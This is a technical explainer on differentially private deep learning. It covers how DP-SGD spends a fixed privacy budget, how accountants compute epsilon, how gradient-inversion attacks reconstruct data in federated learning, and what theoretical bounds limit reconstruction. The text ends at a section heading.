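# Fixed privacy budgets in differentially private deep learning: accuracy loss and gradient leakage

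## What a privacy budget is, how training spends it, and how gradients leak data

Differentially private deep learning trains neural networks so that the finished model depends only slightly on any one record in the training data. The most common method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), limits how far each training example can move the model and adds random noise to every update. Whoever runs the training first sets a privacy budget, which limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any outcome over the whole run. A tighter budget requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate. Under a looser budget, which permits less noise, someone who sees the updates may be able to reconstruct the images or sentences used to compute them.

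That danger is greatest where several parties train one model together, because they constantly send each other updates. Hospitals do this to avoid pooling their patients' files, and developers of phone keyboards do it to improve word prediction. People in the field long assumed that the updates, which are only long lists of numbers, were safe to send.

### What a gradient reveals about its example

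A neural network uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a guess at what the image shows. A loss function measures how wrong the guess is. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps many thousands of times.

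The gradient has one entry for each of the network's weights, usually far more entries than an image has pixels, and the entries depend on the example. In some layers, this dependence is simple enough to undo by hand. For example, a single artificial neuron might multiply three input values by three weights, sum the results and add another adjustable number, called the bias. By the chain rule, the gradient entry for each weight is the matching input value times a common factor, and the entry for the bias is the common factor itself. If the inputs are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 and the factor is −0.4, the weight entries are −0.08, −0.36 and −0.20, and the bias entry is −0.4. Dividing the weight entries by the bias entry recovers the inputs exactly.

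Labels are just as easy to recover. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, showed that the gradient of a single example reveals its true class whenever the classifier uses the usual cross-entropy loss. Training pushes the score of the true class up and all other scores down, so the last layer's gradient has one sign for the true class and the opposite sign for every other class. In language models, the layer that turns words into vectors has non-zero gradient entries only for words that occur in the batch, as Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) describe in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. An observer can therefore tell which words someone's text contains, but not their order. Convolutional and deeper layers mix the input more thoroughly, and averaging over a batch mixes several people's examples together, so recovering an input in these cases takes a search rather than a division.

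### Differential privacy and its two numbers

Differential privacy is a property of a randomised procedure, such as a training run. It concerns pairs of neighbouring datasets, which differ in one record. A procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

S can be any event an outsider might observe, such as the model labeling a certain photograph correctly. If ε (epsilon) is small, the event is nearly as likely without the person's record as with it, so it is weak evidence that the record was in the training data.

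The original definition had no δ (delta), which is an allowance for failure. In the worst case, a procedure can satisfy the inequality and still expose each record outright with probability δ. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, a guide for practitioners, therefore repeat the standard advice to keep δ far below 1/n for a dataset of n records. A common choice, δ = 10⁻⁵, would in that worst case allow an average of 0.5 exposed records in a dataset of 50,000. The Gaussian noise used in DP-SGD does not fail this abruptly. Its guarantee weakens gradually, with a smaller δ corresponding to a larger ε.

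The strength of a privacy guarantee also depends on whether one record means a single training example or everything a user contributed. In a case described by Ponomareva and colleagues, each user supplies up to 20 examples, and a guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ for each example weakens to ε = 40 and δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the user. Definitions of neighbouring datasets also vary, with some researchers adding or removing a record and others swapping one record for another. At the same ε, the swapping version is roughly twice as strong.

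A privacy budget of ε = 1 gives each person slightly more deniability than an old survey technique that the privacy blogger Ted uses to illustrate ε in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*. Each respondent to an awkward yes-or-no question flips a coin in private. On heads they answer truthfully; on tails they flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. People whose true answer is yes then say yes 75% of the time, and those whose true answer is no say yes 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, which makes ε about 1.1.

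According to *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), taking part changes the odds of a correct guess by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7. Ignoring δ, an outsider who thinks there is a 10% chance that a person's record is in the data can raise that estimate to at most 23% after seeing the output. At ε = 8 the factor is 2,981, and the estimate could in principle rise to 99.7%.

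On that reading ε = 8 is next to worthless, yet Ponomareva and colleagues report that deep learning usually accepts values up to 10. Part of the explanation is that the inequality describes the worst procedure that would satisfy it, and DP-SGD is not that procedure. Consider an attacker who tests whether a record was in the training set and will put up with false alarms for 10% of the records that were not. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, give the highest share of true members that such a test can catch under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, when the false alarm rate is α:

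min{1, e^ε·α + δ, 1 − e^(−ε)·(1 − α − δ)}.

With δ = 10⁻⁵, this comes to 27% at ε = 1 and more than 99.9% at ε = 8. But in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) calculated an exact ceiling of 61% for one DP-SGD configuration with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Their conversion for Gaussian noise gives about 16% at ε = 1. The figures differ because a DP-SGD run satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, and a single reported pair is only one point on that curve. A ceiling of 61% offers real but limited protection, since an attacker might still identify six in ten members.

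Comparing two values of ε requires looking at δ as well. Gomez and colleagues point out that Gaussian noise is more private with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁹ than with ε = 6 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

Private training relies on two consequences of the definition. First, later computation cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the data again, a property called post-processing. Second, when a procedure uses the same data repeatedly, the privacy losses add up, and software called a privacy accountant can calculate the total.

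### One step of DP-SGD

A developer could train a model in the ordinary way and blur the finished weights. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, considered this and turned it down. In general there is no useful, tight bound on how much the final weights depend on one example, and noise large enough for the worst case would destroy the model. They put the noise inside the training loop instead. For a dataset of N examples and current weights θ, one step of their algorithm goes like this:

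1. Pick each example independently with probability q, the sampling rate. The batch then holds L = qN examples on average.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss separately for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If gᵢ is longer than the clipping bound C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction: clip(gᵢ) = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C).
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, where σ (sigma) is the noise multiplier, and divide by L. The result is the noisy gradient g̃.
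6. Update the weights: θ ← θ − ηg̃, where η is the learning rate.

Clipping provides the bound that was missing for the final weights. Adding or removing any one example changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most C, and the noise is proportional to C. Differentially private training has to clip each example's gradient separately, since one outlier could otherwise dominate the batch. Ordinary training sometimes clips gradients too, for stability, but clipping the average is usually enough there. If C is low, clipping discards part of the large gradients, but raising C adds more noise to every coordinate, including those where the gradient is close to zero.

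The random sampling also protects privacy, because an observer who cannot tell whether a person's example was in the batch learns less from the step. Abadi and colleagues acknowledge a small mismatch between their analysis, which assumes independent draws, and implementations, which shuffle the data and divide it into groups for efficiency.

### Two meanings of "fixed"

A fixed privacy budget means that a developer sets ε and δ for the whole run before training starts, while constant noise means that the clipping norm C and noise multiplier σ stay the same at every step. Neither implies the other. If a developer holds σ constant but never decides when to stop, the total is not fixed, because the accountant's ε grows with every step. A developer with a fixed total may divide it unevenly among the steps. Leaving sampling aside, two steps with a noise multiplier of 2 use the same amount of the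 budget as one step at 3 followed by one at about 1.6. Abadi and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the clipping and noise parameters may vary during training, but they used constant values in their own experiments.

Adding noise to gradients does not by itself establish a privacy budget. Zhu and colleagues, for example, tested Gaussian noise of various fixed sizes as a defence, but did not clip the gradients. An unclipped gradient can be arbitrarily large, so this noise guarantees no finite ε, however well it may work against a particular attack.

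### Federated learning and the gradient-matching attack

Outsiders most often get to see gradients in federated learning. *Differential Privacy* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2025) describes a round of this training. A central server sends the current weights to some of the participants, or clients, which may be phones or whole institutions. Each client computes an update on its own data and sends back only the update. The server averages the updates, usually counting clients with more data more heavily, and uses the average to set the weights for the next round.

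In the simplest variant, FedSGD, the update is the gradient of one batch. In the more common federated averaging (FedAvg), a client may take several local descent steps and return the changed weights. If the client takes only one step, subtracting the new weights from the old ones and dividing by the learning rate recovers the gradient.

The basic attack on such a gradient comes from Zhu and colleagues. The attacker needs the gradient g, the weights θ at which the client computed it, and the loss function ℓ, all of which a federated server has as a matter of course. The attacker then looks for an input x′ and a label y′ that would have produced the same gradient:

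minimise ‖∇ℓ(F(x′; θ), y′) − g‖² over x′ and y′,

where F is the network and ∇ is the gradient with respect to its weights. The search starts from a dummy image of pure random noise and a random label. The attacker computes the dummy's gradient, measures its squared distance from g, works out how each pixel would have to change to reduce that distance, changes the pixels a little, and starts over. Ordinary training keeps the data as they are and adjusts the weights. Here the weights stay put and the data move. If all goes well, the dummy turns into the client's image as the two gradients converge.

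The method needs second derivatives, so Zhu and colleagues replaced the kinked activation functions in their image networks with smooth ones. Words are discrete, so for text they searched over word vectors and looked up the nearest words at the end. Any ordering of the examples in a batch fits the gradient equally well, which hinders the search, so they updated one dummy example at a time. Later attackers first work out the label from the gradient, as Zhao and colleagues did, and penalise candidate images whose neighbouring pixels differ sharply.

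DP-SGD interferes with the search by clipping the gradient and adding noise. Clipping changes the gradient's length, which an attacker can allow for by clipping the dummy's gradient in the same way. The attacker cannot reproduce the noise, so the input that best matches the noisy gradient fits both the person's data and the noise. An attacker who sees many steps can reduce the effect of the noise. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, build an attack that adds up the mismatch over all the steps of a run. The target example contributes to every step, while the noise is fresh each time and partly cancels.

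### What different attackers see

How much an attacker can do therefore depends on where in the process they stand.

| Attacker | What the attacker sees | Who might be in that position | Does the DP-SGD guarantee apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of raw gradients | Gradients before anyone has added noise | A server that adds the noise itself; an eavesdropper on an unprotected upload | No |
| Single-step observer | The noisy gradient of one step | Someone who intercepts one noisy update | Yes, and one step costs less than the whole run |
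| Whole-run observer | The noisy gradients of every step, and so every intermediate model | A server that receives only noisy gradients | Yes; the standard proof covers exactly this case |
| Holder of the final model | The weights at the end of training | Anyone who downloads the model | Yes, perhaps with room to spare |

The standard proof treats the complete sequence of noisy gradients as the output of the procedure. The final weights are computed from that sequence, so by post-processing they have at least the same protection. Hayes and colleagues note that in some mathematically tractable settings they have more. The proof also assumes, again in the attacker's favor, an "informed adversary" who knows every record in the dataset except the target. Few real attackers know that much, but any limit that holds against this adversary also holds against attackers who know less.

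DP-SGD does not protect gradients from an attacker who reads them before noise is added. If the server has already stored a client's unprotected update, a small ε for the finished model does not protect that update. Ponomareva and colleagues say that the main defences before noise is added are encryption and strict control over who has access.

Privacy and accuracy both depend on who adds the noise. In the central arrangement, the server collects raw updates, clips them and adds noise once to the sum. This loses the least accuracy, but the clients have to trust the server. In the local arrangement, each client adds noise before sending anything, which protects it from the server as well. But each client must add enough noise to hide its own contribution, so accuracy usually suffers badly. Distributed differential privacy is a compromise in which each client adds a small share of the noise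 and a cryptographic protocol, secure aggregation, lets the server see only the total. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that each of n clients can then typically add 1/√n of the noise required in the local arrangement, or a hundredth with 10,000 clients. Each share is too small to protect a client on its own, so the privacy guarantee depends on secure aggregation.

Most research assumes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol and only studies what it receives. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) calls this the assumption behind most deployed federated systems. A malicious server instead sends clients altered weights that make the returned gradients more revealing, and *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) presents several ways to choose those weights. *TIGER* (2026) adds that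 clients may notice the changes if they can inspect the model. Altered weights do not break the privacy guarantee when the clients themselves clip their gradients and add sufficient noise, because the clipping bound holds for any weights. Clients that leave the noise to the server do not have this protection.

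## How a budget fixed in advance sets the noise in every training step

After choosing ε and δ, a developer needs to set the noise multiplier σ before training can start. The required σ also depends on the sampling rate q and the number of steps T. Privacy accountants compute ε from σ, q, T and δ, so in practice the software tries different values of σ to find the smallest one that keeps ε within the budget. That value depends heavily on the accountant's mathematics.

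In *Gradient Leakage Attack Resilient Deep Learning*, Wei and Liu (2021) train on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. They use batches of 600, so q = 0.01, and train for 10,000 steps, or 100 passes over the data (epochs). They set σ = 6 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Depending on the accounting method, ε for this run ranges from 0.82 to 123.

### The cost of one step

Suppose an observer knows every other example in the batch and wants to know whether the target is also there. The target shifts the sum of clipped gradients by at most C, and the noise has standard deviation σC. After dividing by C, the observer has to tell a bell curve centred on 0 from one centred on 1, both with standard deviation σ. Van Dijk and Nguyen (2023) conclude in *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* that the guarantee depends on σ and not on C. Doubling C leaves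 ε unchanged but doubles the noise the model receives.

Adding Gaussian noise in proportion to the largest possible shift is known as the Gaussian mechanism. By the textbook theorem, one such release satisfies (ε₀, δ)-differential privacy with

ε₀ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / σ,

as long as the result is below 1. With σ = 6 and δ = 10⁻⁵ this comes to 4.845/6, or 0.81.

Random sampling lowers this cost, since at q = 0.01 any given example sits out 99 steps in 100. The theorem on amplification by sampling gives the cost with respect to the whole dataset:

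ε₁ = ln(1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1)) and δ₁ = qδ.

For small ε₀ this is close to multiplying by q. Here 0.81 shrinks to about 0.0123.

### Adding up 10,000 steps

Simple composition sums the ε values across all steps and, separately, the δ values. Ten thousand steps with ε = 0.0123 each give a total ε of about 123, which is too large to guarantee meaningful privacy.

The sum is so large because it assumes the worst outcome at every step. What an observer learns from a step is the privacy loss, the logarithm of how much likelier the observed gradient is with the target's record than without it. The noise makes this loss positive at some steps and negative at others, so over a long run much of it cancels, and the fluctuations grow with √T instead of T. Advanced composition makes use of this at the price of a small extra failure probability δ′:

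ε = ε₁√(2T ln(1/δ′)) + Tε₁(e^ε₁ − 1).

With δ′ = 10⁻⁵ the two terms are 5.92 and 1.53, which add up to 7.45.

Abadi and colleagues brought the figure down much further with the moments accountant. Advanced composition takes only an (ε, δ) pair from each step and ignores the shape of the noise. The moments accountant tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss through its log moments, α(λ) = ln E[exp(λ · loss)], for a range of values of λ. Log moments of successive steps add up, and at the end a tail bound converts the total into a guarantee:

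δ = min over λ of exp(α(λ) − λε).

A version of this calculation fits on a few lines. Without sampling, the log moment of a Gaussian step is exactly ρλ(λ + 1), where ρ = 1/(2σ²) is the step's privacy charge. A variant of differential privacy built on this charge goes by the name of zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP. With sampling there is no formula this short, but Wei and Liu use a charge of q²/σ² per step, valid if q is below 1/(16σ). In the example that limit is 0.0104, so q = 0.01 only just qualifies. The rest is arithmetic:

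1. One step costs 0.0001/36, so 10,000 steps cost ρ = 1/36 ≈ 0.0278.
2. The tail bound becomes δ = min over λ of exp(ρλ(λ + 1) − λε). The minimum lies at λ = (ε − ρ)/(2ρ), which gives δ = exp(−(ε − ρ)²/(4ρ)).
3. Solving for ε gives ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).
4. Since ln(10⁵) = 11.513, the square root is √0.3198 = 0.5655, and ε = 0.0278 + 1.1310 = 1.159.

The moments accountant uses numerical integration instead of the per-step term q²/σ², which gives 0.823. Nearly all of the difference comes from a factor of two in that term. When σ is this large, the value for a sampled step is close to q²/(2σ²), and substituting this into the same formula gives 0.81.

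| Accounting method | ε in Wei and Liu's calculation | ε when the total δ really is 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Simple composition | 123.354 | about 158 |
| Advanced composition | 7.450 | about 10.7 |
| zCDP formula | 1.159 | 1.159 |
| Moments accountant | 0.823 | 0.823 |

The last column corrects for a choice of δ that makes the two older methods look better than they are. Their figures use a δ of 10⁻⁵ for each step before sampling. Sampling reduces that to 10⁻⁷ per step, which adds up to 10⁻³ over 10,000 steps.

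All four rows have the same noise and the same protection, and differ only in the privacy bound that can be proved. A tighter bound still helps a developer with a fixed budget, who can prove the same ε with less noise and so train a better model.

Most work now expresses the log moments as Rényi divergences, which measure the distance between probability distributions and are indexed by an order α = λ + 1. For example, *DP-Muon* (Kim and Fan, 2026) obtains its budget by minimising T·R(α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) over α, where R(α) is the Rényi cost of one sampled step. The tightest accountants compute the distribution of the total privacy loss numerically instead of using moments. For 10,000 steps in a single epoch with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) reports an ε below 3.43 from Rényi accounting and below 1.96 from the numerical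 method.

### Solving for σ

Apart from constants, the moments accountant comes down to one relation, ε ≈ q√(T ln(1/δ))/σ. For a developer with a fixed budget it reads the other way round:

σ ≈ c · q√(T ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The constant c is 2 in the zCDP formula and close to √2 under the moments accountant. The relation holds for moderate budgets and for σ of about 1 or more. At lower noise, the privacy loss per step grows much faster than 1/σ².

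Under the zCDP formula, halving the worked example's budget to ε = 0.58 raises the required σ from 6 to 11.9. Quadrupling the number of steps at the original budget raises it to 12. Reducing δ by a factor of 100,000, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰, raises σ only to 8.4, because ln(1/δ) doubles and σ grows by a factor of about √2. The required noise is therefore much less sensitive to δ than to ε.

These values only illustrate the scaling and can't replace a privacy accountant's calculation, because q = 0.01 exceeds the formula's formal limit of 1/(16σ) once σ passes 6.25. Results from privacy accountants follow the same scaling, however. At σ = 4, Abadi and colleagues found that quadrupling training from 100 to 400 epochs almost exactly doubled ε, from 1.26 to 2.55. With the older composition theorem, they got 9.34 and 24.22.

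### Noise against signal

What σ does to the model depends on the size of the noise relative to the gradient it covers. After division by the batch size B, every coordinate of the averaged gradient carries noise with standard deviation σC/B. A network with d weights has d such coordinates. Their squares add up to about d(σC/B)², so the noise vector has length of about

σC√d / B.

The signal is an average of B vectors, none longer than C, so it cannot be longer than C. With σ = 6, d = 100,000 and B = 600, the noise has length 6 × 316/600 × C, or about 3.2C. This is roughly three times the length of the longest possible signal, and real signals are shorter because the vectors from different examples point in different directions.

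Training can still work because the noise spreads over all 100,000 directions. Its standard deviation along any single direction, including the gradient's own, is only 0.01C. Each step makes some progress but also moves the weights randomly in every other direction, which raises the loss where it curves upward.

*Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (2026) reports this ratio for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes, and CIFAR-100, a set of the same size with a hundred classes. With batches of 4,096, the signal was 1.75 times as long as the noise on CIFAR-10 but only 0.20 times as long on CIFAR-100. Halving the batch size lowered the ratios to 0.68 and 0.12. The signal was also concentrated in few directions. In one image network at ε = 4, noise raised the gradient's effective rank, a rough count of the directions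 that matter, from about 11 to about 197.

Lowering the clipping bound gives limited relief, because once C is below the length of most gradients, the signal shrinks along with the noise and the clipped average may point somewhere else. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C at the median length of the unclipped gradients. Even a well-chosen constant C causes trouble late in training. As van Dijk and Nguyen point out, the average gradient tends to zero near a minimum while the noise stays the same size, which limits how close the model can get. (This is one motive for changing the noise between steps.)

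### Why longer training means noisier steps

If T steps split a total privacy budget ρ equally, each can use ρ/T. The amount a step uses is proportional to 1/σ², so σ has to grow in proportion to √T. Adding steps therefore makes every step noisier, whereas in ordinary training it only adds computing time.

Extra steps do average out some noise, and a rough calculation shows whether that makes up for it. Suppose, very optimistically, that every clipped gradient has length C and that all of them point the same way for the whole run. After T steps the signals add up to TC. The noise is independent from step to step, so its total length is only √T · σC√d/B. The ratio of noise to signal is then σ√d/(B√T), or about 0.03 in the worked example, far better than the ratio of 3.2 at a single step. But σ itself depends on T. Inserting the value that the budget demands, with c = √2 and q = B/N for a dataset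 of N examples, gives

noise / signal ≈ √(2d ln(1/δ)) / (εN).

The ratio does not depend on the number of steps T or the batch size B, because under a fixed budget extra steps average out exactly as much noise as they add. It depends only on the number of weights, the budget and the number of examples, so for a given network only more data or a looser budget can improve it. In real training the gradients change direction as the weights move, so T and B still matter, but they do so by affecting the optimisation rather than by saving privacy.

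More steps don't require a larger σ if the batches shrink in proportion. Taking four times as many steps with a quarter of the batch size keeps the number of epochs the same and halves q√T, so σ can fall from 6 to about 3. The noise in the averaged gradient still doubles, because σ halves while the batch size falls from 600 to 150. Van Dijk, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Bringing Differential Private SGD to Practice* that, for a fixed number of epochs and ε below about 0.5, σ = √(2(ε + ln(1/δ)))/ε suffices for any large enough number of steps. For 100 epochs with ε = 0.4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, that means σ = 12.2 for any run of 50,000 steps or more. This removes the ceiling on the number of steps, as they say, but a run with ten times the steps has a tenth of the batch size, and so ten times the noise in each averaged gradient.

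The budget also has to cover any search for good settings. Kim and Fan warn that their reported budgets apply to a single configured run, and that choosing the best of several private runs uses additional privacy budget, even when the data used to compare them are public. If a developer adds up the privacy losses of ten full trial runs, σ rises by a factor of √10, from 6 to 19, as it would if training lasted ten times as long.

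### What no private method can avoid

The calculation above concerns DP-SGD, and a cleverer algorithm might conceivably do better. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved that in the worst case it cannot do much better. For n records and p parameters, they showed that every (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm has some dataset on which, with probability at least 1/3, its average loss exceeds the best achievable loss by at least a constant times

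min(1, √p / (εn)).

Apart from the logarithmic factor, this bound is the ratio from the previous section. The original result is for the loss summed over all records, which is n times as large. Noisy gradient descent matches the bound up to logarithmic factors.

The proof uses a very simple learning problem. Each record is a vector of length 1, and the loss is lowest when the parameters point in the direction of the records' sum. Private algorithms cannot estimate the average of such records with error below about √p/(εn). In the hard datasets, the records nearly cancel, leaving a sum just short enough for that error to obscure its direction.

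The theorem assumes that the loss is convex, which makes every local minimum a global one, and that one record's loss changes by at most 1 when the parameters move a distance of 1. It also assumes that the parameters lie in a bounded region and that δ is much smaller than 1/n. If the loss curves upward everywhere at some minimum rate, the bound improves to the order of p/(ε²n²).

Neural network losses are not convex, so the theorem does not predict the loss of any particular network. But it rules out any guarantee better than √p/(εn) that holds for all losses, since those include the convex ones. Ignoring the unknown constant, the bound for 60,000 records and ε = 0.823 is about 0.006 with 100,000 parameters and 0.2 with 100 million. The error on real datasets can be lower than the worst case. Abadi and colleagues found that widening their network did not lower its accuracy, which fits the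 observation that gradients concentrate in few directions. The theorem also means that no way of dividing the budget among the steps can change the worst-case order of the error. A better division can only reduce the error by constant or logarithmic factors, or exploit features of the particular dataset.

### Random sampling on paper, shuffling in code

Every small ε in this section depends on amplification by sampling. Without it, each of the 100 epochs in the worked example would add the full 1/(2σ²) = 1/72 to the privacy loss, for a total of 1.39 and an ε of 9.4. Bringing ε back down to 0.82 would require a σ of about 59.

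The proofs assume independent draws, known as Poisson sampling, but most training code shuffles the data once per epoch and cuts them into equal batches. Chua and colleagues say shuffling is more practical because random access is slow when the data do not fit in memory, and batches of varying size are awkward for software that compiles for fixed shapes. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) and *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) both describe the resulting habit of training with shuffled batches but reporting the ε for Poisson sampling.

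Chua and colleagues showed that shuffling can have a much larger ε than Poisson sampling at the same noise level. For a single epoch of 10,000 steps with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Poisson sampling has an ε below 1.96, while shuffling has an ε above 10.99. Processing the data in a fixed order gives 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no privacy here. At σ = 1.3, ε is 0.031 for Poisson sampling and 0.26 for shuffling, a larger ratio but a much smaller absolute difference.

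The cause is the fixed batch size. An observer who knows all the other records can use the batches that contain only those records to identify the batch where the target is or would have been, so shuffling no longer hides its location. Poisson sampling does not reveal the location, because each record's presence in a batch is independent of the others'. Equal-sized batches also require more noise when neighbouring datasets differ by a swap. As van Dijk and Nguyen explain, one gradient then replaces another, which can shift the sum by 2C instead of C, so the noise has to double for the same guarantee.

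*Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) notes that the result of Chua and colleagues covers one epoch and shows a large gap mainly at small σ. The true ε for a shuffled version of the worked example is uncertain, but 9.4 is a safe upper limit because Chua and colleagues prove that shuffling is never worse than a fixed order. That limit is more than ten times the 0.82 that a Poisson accountant would report. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (Che and Xu, 2026) reports that tight accounting for shuffling is still an open problem and that audits have put the gap at up to four times the reported guarantee.

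Ertan and van Dijk ask how small σ can be before privacy fails. For one shuffled epoch of M updates, either σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M) or an attacker gains a clear advantage. With M = 10,000 the threshold is 0.23, and below it an attacker can keep the rates of both false alarms and misses to about 27%. The same limit applies to Poisson sampling up to a constant factor. Ertan and van Dijk conclude that strong privacy and high accuracy are incompatible under the standard worst-case assumptions. The threshold alone does not establish this, since σ = 6 is well above it. Exceeding the threshold also does not ensure privacy, since Chua and colleagues' run with σ = 0.5 exceeds it and still has an ε above 10.99.

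The leading candidate to replace both methods is random allocation, which assigns each example to k randomly chosen steps out of T. Batch sizes stay nearly constant, and the privacy is close to that of Poisson sampling at rate k/T. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) supplies tight closed-form bounds for it. Che and Xu prove that Rényi figures computed for Poisson sampling at whole-number orders of 2 and above remain valid for random allocation, at least for bounding how visible a record's presence is. Poisson results from the tighter numerical accountants, which use the full distribution of the privacy loss, do not remain valid, so developers must either assume a slightly higher sampling rate or calculate the privacy of random allocation directly.

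## What theory says a fixed budget prevents an attacker from reconstructing

A privacy budget does not directly give the probability that someone could recover a patient's scan or a car owner's number plate from the gradients. Bourne and Allison (2026) point out in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* that this probability matters most when everyone already knows who is in the data and only the content of the records is secret. On a social network, for example, membership is public but private messages are not.

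### Blind guesses and the simplest bound

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, made the question precise. Their attacker knows every record except the target z and has some idea of what z might be, expressed as a probability distribution. After seeing the output θ of training, the attacker makes a guess R(θ). An error function ℓ measures how far the guess is from the truth, and the attack succeeds if the error is at most a chosen threshold η. Training is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if, for every attack R and every choice of the other records,

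Pr[ℓ(z, R(θ)) ≤ η] ≤ γ.

The probability covers both the draw of z and the randomness of training.

On its own, γ may say little about privacy, because it depends so heavily on the data and the error function, as *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) notes. If a secret has two equally likely values, an attacker who never looks at a gradient is right half the time. Balle and colleagues therefore measure γ against the blind-guess probability,

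κ = max over z₀ of Pr[ℓ(z, z₀) ≤ η],

which is the success rate of the best fixed guess z₀. A bound on γ then follows in three steps:

1. Suppose the developer trains without the target. The output has nothing to do with z, so no attack succeeds with probability above κ.
2. Now put the target back. Under pure ε-differential privacy, where δ = 0, no event becomes more than e^ε times as likely. This includes the event that the attacker's guess lands close to z.
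3. Averaging over the possible values of z gives γ ≤ κ·e^ε.

Hayes and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants only the four digits on the number plate of a car in a training photograph. If all 10,000 combinations are equally likely, κ is 1/10,000. At ε = 4 the factor e^ε is 54.6, so the attacker succeeds with probability at most 0.55%. An attacker who already knows two of the digits starts from κ = 1/100, and the bound rises to 55%.

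A non-zero δ barely changes the bound. Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues (2023) prove in *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy* that it becomes κ·e^ε + δ. But the bound grows quickly with ε. For the full number plate it reaches 100% at ε = 9.2, which is within the range usually accepted in deep learning, and beyond that point it no longer limits the attacker's chance of success.

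### A tighter bound from the noise itself

Since DP-SGD leaks less than the worst procedure its budget allows, Hayes and colleagues drop ε and work with the noise directly. Let Q be the distribution of everything the attacker sees when training leaves the target out, and P the distribution when training includes it. Their bound is the highest probability that any event E can have under P if it has probability at most κ under Q:

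γ ≤ max{P(E) : Q(E) ≤ κ}.

When every step uses the whole dataset (q = 1), a short calculation gives the answer. As in the previous section, the target shifts the sum at step t by at most 1, in units of C, against noise with standard deviation σₜ. In the worst case the shift is exactly 1 at every step. P and Q are then two identical bell-shaped clouds whose centres lie μ standard deviations apart, where

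μ² = Σ 1/σₜ².

Only the line between the centres matters. Along it, the event that best favours P is that the observation lies beyond some cut-off. Setting the cut-off so that this happens with probability κ under Q gives

γ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. For the number plate, Φ⁻¹(1/10,000) is −3.72. With μ = 1 the bound is Φ(−2.72), or about 0.3%, and with μ = 3 it is Φ(−0.72), or about 24%.

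The table applies the formula to secrets of different sizes. The second column gives the ε that the same noise satisfies at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| μ | ε | Ten-digit number | Four-digit plate | One of ten images | One of two values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 0.000004% | 0.33% | 39% | 84% |
| 2 | 10.0 | 0.0006% | 4.3% | 76% | 98% |
| 3 | 16.7 | 0.04% | 24% | 96% | 99.9% |

At μ = 3 the simple bound is useless for the number plate, since e^16.7 is about 18 million. Balle and colleagues had already improved on it with a formula based on the total privacy charge ρ, which equals μ²/2:

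γ ≤ exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)²), as long as ρ is below ln(1/κ).

This comes to 43% for the plate at μ = 3. The Gaussian formula gives a lower figure, 24%, for the same noise because it uses the exact shape of the two distributions.

With random sampling, no such formula exists. P becomes a mixture, because the target takes part in each step only with probability q. Hayes and colleagues estimate the bound by simulation. They draw a million samples from Q, rank them by how much likelier each would be under P, keep the top fraction κ, and average the likelihood ratios of the ones they kept over the whole million. This breaks down for well-hidden secrets, since at κ = 10⁻⁷ even a million samples leave nothing to keep. Kaissis and colleagues replace the simulation with a series approximation that takes about 1.5 seconds. For long runs they also use a simpler approximation, which keeps the Gaussian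 formula but sets

μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

For the run of 10,000 steps with σ = 6 and q = 0.01 from the previous section, this gives μ = 0.17. An attacker who sees every noisy gradient would then have at most about a 0.02% chance of finding the number plate, twice the chance of a blind guess.

### Limits on information and on average error

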